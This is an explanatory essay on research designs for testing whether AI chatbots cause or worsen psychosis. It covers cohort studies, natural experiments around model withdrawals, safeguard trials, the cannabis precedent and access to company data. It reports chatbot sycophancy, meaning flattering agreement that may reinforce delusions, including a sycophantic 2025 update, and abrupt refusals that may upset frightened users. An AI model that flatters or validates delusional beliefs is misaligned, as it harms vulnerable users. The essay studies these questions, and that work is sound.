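Researchers could recruit people before they become psychotic and measure their symptoms and chatbot use every month. They could then check whether people who use chatbots more in March hold strange beliefs more firmly in April, after allowing for how firmly they held them in March, and whether people with firmer beliefs in March use chatbots more in April. Buck and Maheux, whose survey of young adults could not show which came first, call for studies that follow people over time and for usage data taken from devices.

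First psychotic episodes are so rare in the general population that such a study would probably recruit from clinics for people at high risk. Most people at these clinics came because they already had mild symptoms, so chatbot use that is itself an early sign of psychosis may have begun before the first interview. The study would therefore be better at showing whether chatbots worsen symptoms than whether they start them. It would also miss people like the Danish student, who had no known risk that would have sent him to a clinic.

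Sample size is a problem even there. Suppose 500 people take part, 100 of them use chatbots heavily, and 15% of the others become psychotic. If heavy use raised the risk by half, to 22.5%, the study would find no statistically significant difference more than half the time.

### Search engines, games and sleepless nights

To learn whether conversation with a chatbot has an effect of its own, researchers need to compare it with another activity that people do alone late at night. If people who stay up all night playing online games became psychotic as often as those who stay up talking to a chatbot, lost sleep or isolation would explain the episodes better than sycophancy.

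People also type strange ideas into search engines. Kirschenbaum, Birnbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Google search activity in early psychosis*, read the searches that 20 people had made in the six months before their first admission for psychosis. Fifteen had made searches that the reviewers associated with delusions. The reviewers knew that everyone in the sample had become psychotic, which may have made ambiguous searches look stranger. Still, the study suggests that many patients would have put delusional ideas into a chatbot even if its replies had no influence on them. Researchers would therefore need to compare what happened next, for example whether similar patients became more certain after a chatbot's reply than after a page of search results.

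People choose their own activities, though, and the illness may influence that choice. A young man who thinks he has found a hidden pattern has more reason to open a chatbot than a football game. Age can also distort the comparison. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, the early phase of schizophrenia usually appears at the ages when people use chatbots most. Unless researchers compare people of the same age, chatbot users will seem to be at higher risk than people who stay up watching television.

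### When a company changes the model overnight

Companies sometimes replace or withdraw a chatbot for everyone at once, and patients have no say in the timing. If a sycophantic model had been triggering psychosis, first episodes should become less common after its removal. Researchers could compare weekly hospital admissions before and after the change, a method called an interrupted time series.

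Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, used this method on Reddit posts. They identified 30 changes to chatbots that people used for companionship, including the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and had enough posts to analyse 19. The controls were forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Immediately after the changes, posts in the affected communities showed more anxiety, stress and suicidal expression, and more emotional arousal of the kind found in grief. Changes that removed something users relied on for the relationship had larger effects on several of these measures.

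Some of this distress reflects how Do and colleagues chose which changes to study. Unless a companion had vanished altogether, they included a change only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. The figures also describe whole communities, so they could rise because upset users posted more and contented users posted less. But the study shows why it is difficult to learn from the withdrawal of a chatbot. The loss may itself distress a vulnerable person enough to make them ill, which could cancel out any benefit from the end of the chatbot's flattery.

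Admissions would be a better measure than Reddit posts, but far less sensitive. If GPT-4o had been increasing first episodes by 2% in a country of 100 million people, we probably could not detect the change even by comparing admissions in the six months before its removal with those in the six months after. Admissions could also change because many students start university in the weeks after August.

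A rule that applies to only one age group would allow a sharper comparison. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. Researchers could compare how hospital admissions for psychosis changed among 17-year-olds, who lost access, and 18-year-olds, who kept it. Both groups would have experienced the same season and news, and similar exams. An effect would still be hard to detect, because many 17-year-olds can enter a false age or open another company's app, and very few people of either age become psychotic in a given month.

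### Trials of safeguards

The clearest test of cause would be to randomly assign vulnerable people to a sycophantic or a critical chatbot and count the psychotic episodes in each group. That would be unethical because it could lead to a long illness or a suicide.

A trial can avoid this by adding safeguards. It would enroll patients who already use chatbots and intend to continue, and randomly assign each of them a less agreeable setting, a limit on use after midnight, both or neither. Clinicians who did not know the assignments would then rate symptoms and record relapses. If the midnight limit helped and the less agreeable setting did not, lost sleep would be the more likely cause. If doctors were unwilling to leave anyone unprotected for long, every patient could eventually receive the safeguards, in random order. Morrin and colleagues propose a similar approach, with supervised experiments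 that compare levels of sycophancy and ways of ending a conversation.

They also warn that safeguards may themselves do harm. Many chatbots abruptly refuse to continue when a dangerous topic comes up. In psychotherapy, a premature or imposed ending is associated with poorer outcomes, and a sudden refusal might have a similar effect on a frightened user.

Such a trial would reveal more about whether AI systems amplify psychosis than about whether they cause first episodes, because relapses are much more common than first episodes. Suppose 40% of patients relapse within a year and a safeguard cuts this to 30%. About 350 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. For first episodes in the general population, even a million users in each group would be too few to detect the effect of a safeguard that prevented one in ten. Ten million in each group would be enough,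 but only a large company could run a trial of that size.

A disappointing result would be hard to interpret, since a patient who dislikes the cautious chatbot can simply install another one.

### How long it took with cannabis

Cannabis is a useful comparison because psychiatrists have considered much the same explanations for its link with psychosis. Cannabis may cause psychosis, people may use it because they are becoming ill, or the same people may be prone to both.

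Cohort studies established the order of events. In 1987 Sven Andréasson and his Swedish colleagues reported on some 45,000 conscripts followed through records for 15 years. Men who had used cannabis more than 50 times by conscription were about six times as likely as non-users to develop schizophrenia. The gap shrank considerably after adjustment for other differences between the men, but it did not disappear. Cannabis use prompted by early signs of illness could still explain part of the gap, although this explanation is less plausible for men who fell ill many years later.

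Later research also looked at dose. *Cannabis and psychosis* (Bramness, 2026) reports that heavy use and an early start both substantially increase the risks, especially in vulnerable people, and that cannabis has become much stronger. As the invented example shows, an apparent dose effect can be misleading. It is more convincing when the use came years before the illness, and when a stronger product carries more risk than a weaker one among people who use it equally often. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be to compare people who spent the same number of hours with more or less sycophantic models.

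In 2016, almost three decades after the Swedish report, Gage and colleagues concluded in a review that there was "strong enough evidence to warrant a public health message" about cannabis and psychosis. Underwood and Hall (2026), in *Cannabis and Psychosis*, recall that considerable uncertainty remained over whether the link was directly causal. Gage and colleagues suggested investigating this with a genetic test called Mendelian randomisation. People receive their genes before they can fall ill or choose a drug, so if gene variants that make cannabis use more likely are also more common in people with psychosis, cannabis probably contributes to the illness. Researchers can also test whether variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia make cannabis use more likely.

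In 2016 nobody had identified genetic variants that reliably predicted cannabis use, and Underwood and Hall write that methods using such variants are only now becoming feasible. Genetic analyses have so far found some evidence that cannabis use and psychosis influence each other. These analyses are also limited because a variant may affect drug use and psychosis through separate routes. For example, a variant that makes people impulsive could affect both.

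Bramness describes short psychotic episodes caused by cannabis as well documented, with most resolving within days, but says that some debate persists about whether the drug can cause a lasting psychosis. Seeing what happens when people stop using it has not clearly settled the cause either. In *Psychosis associated with cannabis withdrawal*, Chesney, Reilly and colleagues (2025) found 44 people in the literature who had become psychotic just after stopping. Similarly, if someone became psychotic just after losing access to a chatbot, that would not show that the chatbot had been harmless.

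Chatbot researchers can use logs that record every message to the second, whereas cannabis researchers have often had to rely on what people remembered or were willing to admit. But a cohort study takes years, and the model its members used may no longer exist by the time the results are in. A genetic test of causation is even further off, because it would need variants that predict chatbot use specifically, and the most likely candidates would probably also affect loneliness, education or sleep.

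### Studies under way

A project by UCSF and Stanford is among the first to compare patients' chat logs with their medical records. UCSF (2026) announced it in January and expected it to start later in the year. By the autumn, according to UCSF Magazine, the researchers were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs. The researchers want to know, for example, whether people who are depressed, manic or psychotic use different words or write more.

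Treatment records may help date the start of an illness, and patients with depression can serve as a comparison for those with psychosis. But the main aim is to recognise illness in a chat log, not to establish what caused it. López González reports that Sarma hopes to find markers of an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The sample will also be limited to patients who agree to take part, and those who believe the clinic is spying on them are unlikely to hand over their messages.

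The same group is developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use. Some questions resemble those asked about gambling, such as whether the person has tried to stop and failed. Others ask whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to family and friends, and whether they believe it is conscious. A long-term study could use such a questionnaire to measure all participants' chatbot habits in the same way. It should probably leave out the question about consciousness, though, because a "yes" may already be part of a delusion.

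Other clinicians want research that starts before the outcome is known. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt study, calls for prospective studies that include chat logs. Morrin and colleagues propose a permanent system in which clinicians report suspected cases, patients donate their transcripts, and researchers link both to admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. This system would produce better case histories, but to measure risk it would also need transcripts from people who stayed well, few of whom have a reason to donate.

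### What only the companies hold

A patient can give researchers his own chat logs, and a hospital can supply the date of his admission, but only the companies have everyone else's logs. They can count how many people chatted for six hours a night last month and how many of those returned to ordinary use in the following weeks. They also know which version of a model wrote each reply, what hidden instructions it had and when its behaviour changed. Outside researchers would need all three to test whether a more sycophantic version did more harm.

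Companies already sort messages for signs of illness. As *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes, OpenAI's published estimates depend on its own classifiers, whose error rate outsiders can't check. Outsiders also can't see whether the 0.07% of users flagged one week are mostly the same people as the next. If they are, the figure may largely reflect long-standing illness. A mostly new group each week would be more worrying, though many of the new people could be false alarms.

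Companies also run experiments. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update of April 2025 on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. A company that gives a safeguard to a random half of its users is running a trial too large for any university to afford. But the company can't see which users are later admitted to hospital. In a country with a national health register, an independent body could link the company's records to the register for users who consented, without showing the company their diagnoses or the hospital their messages.
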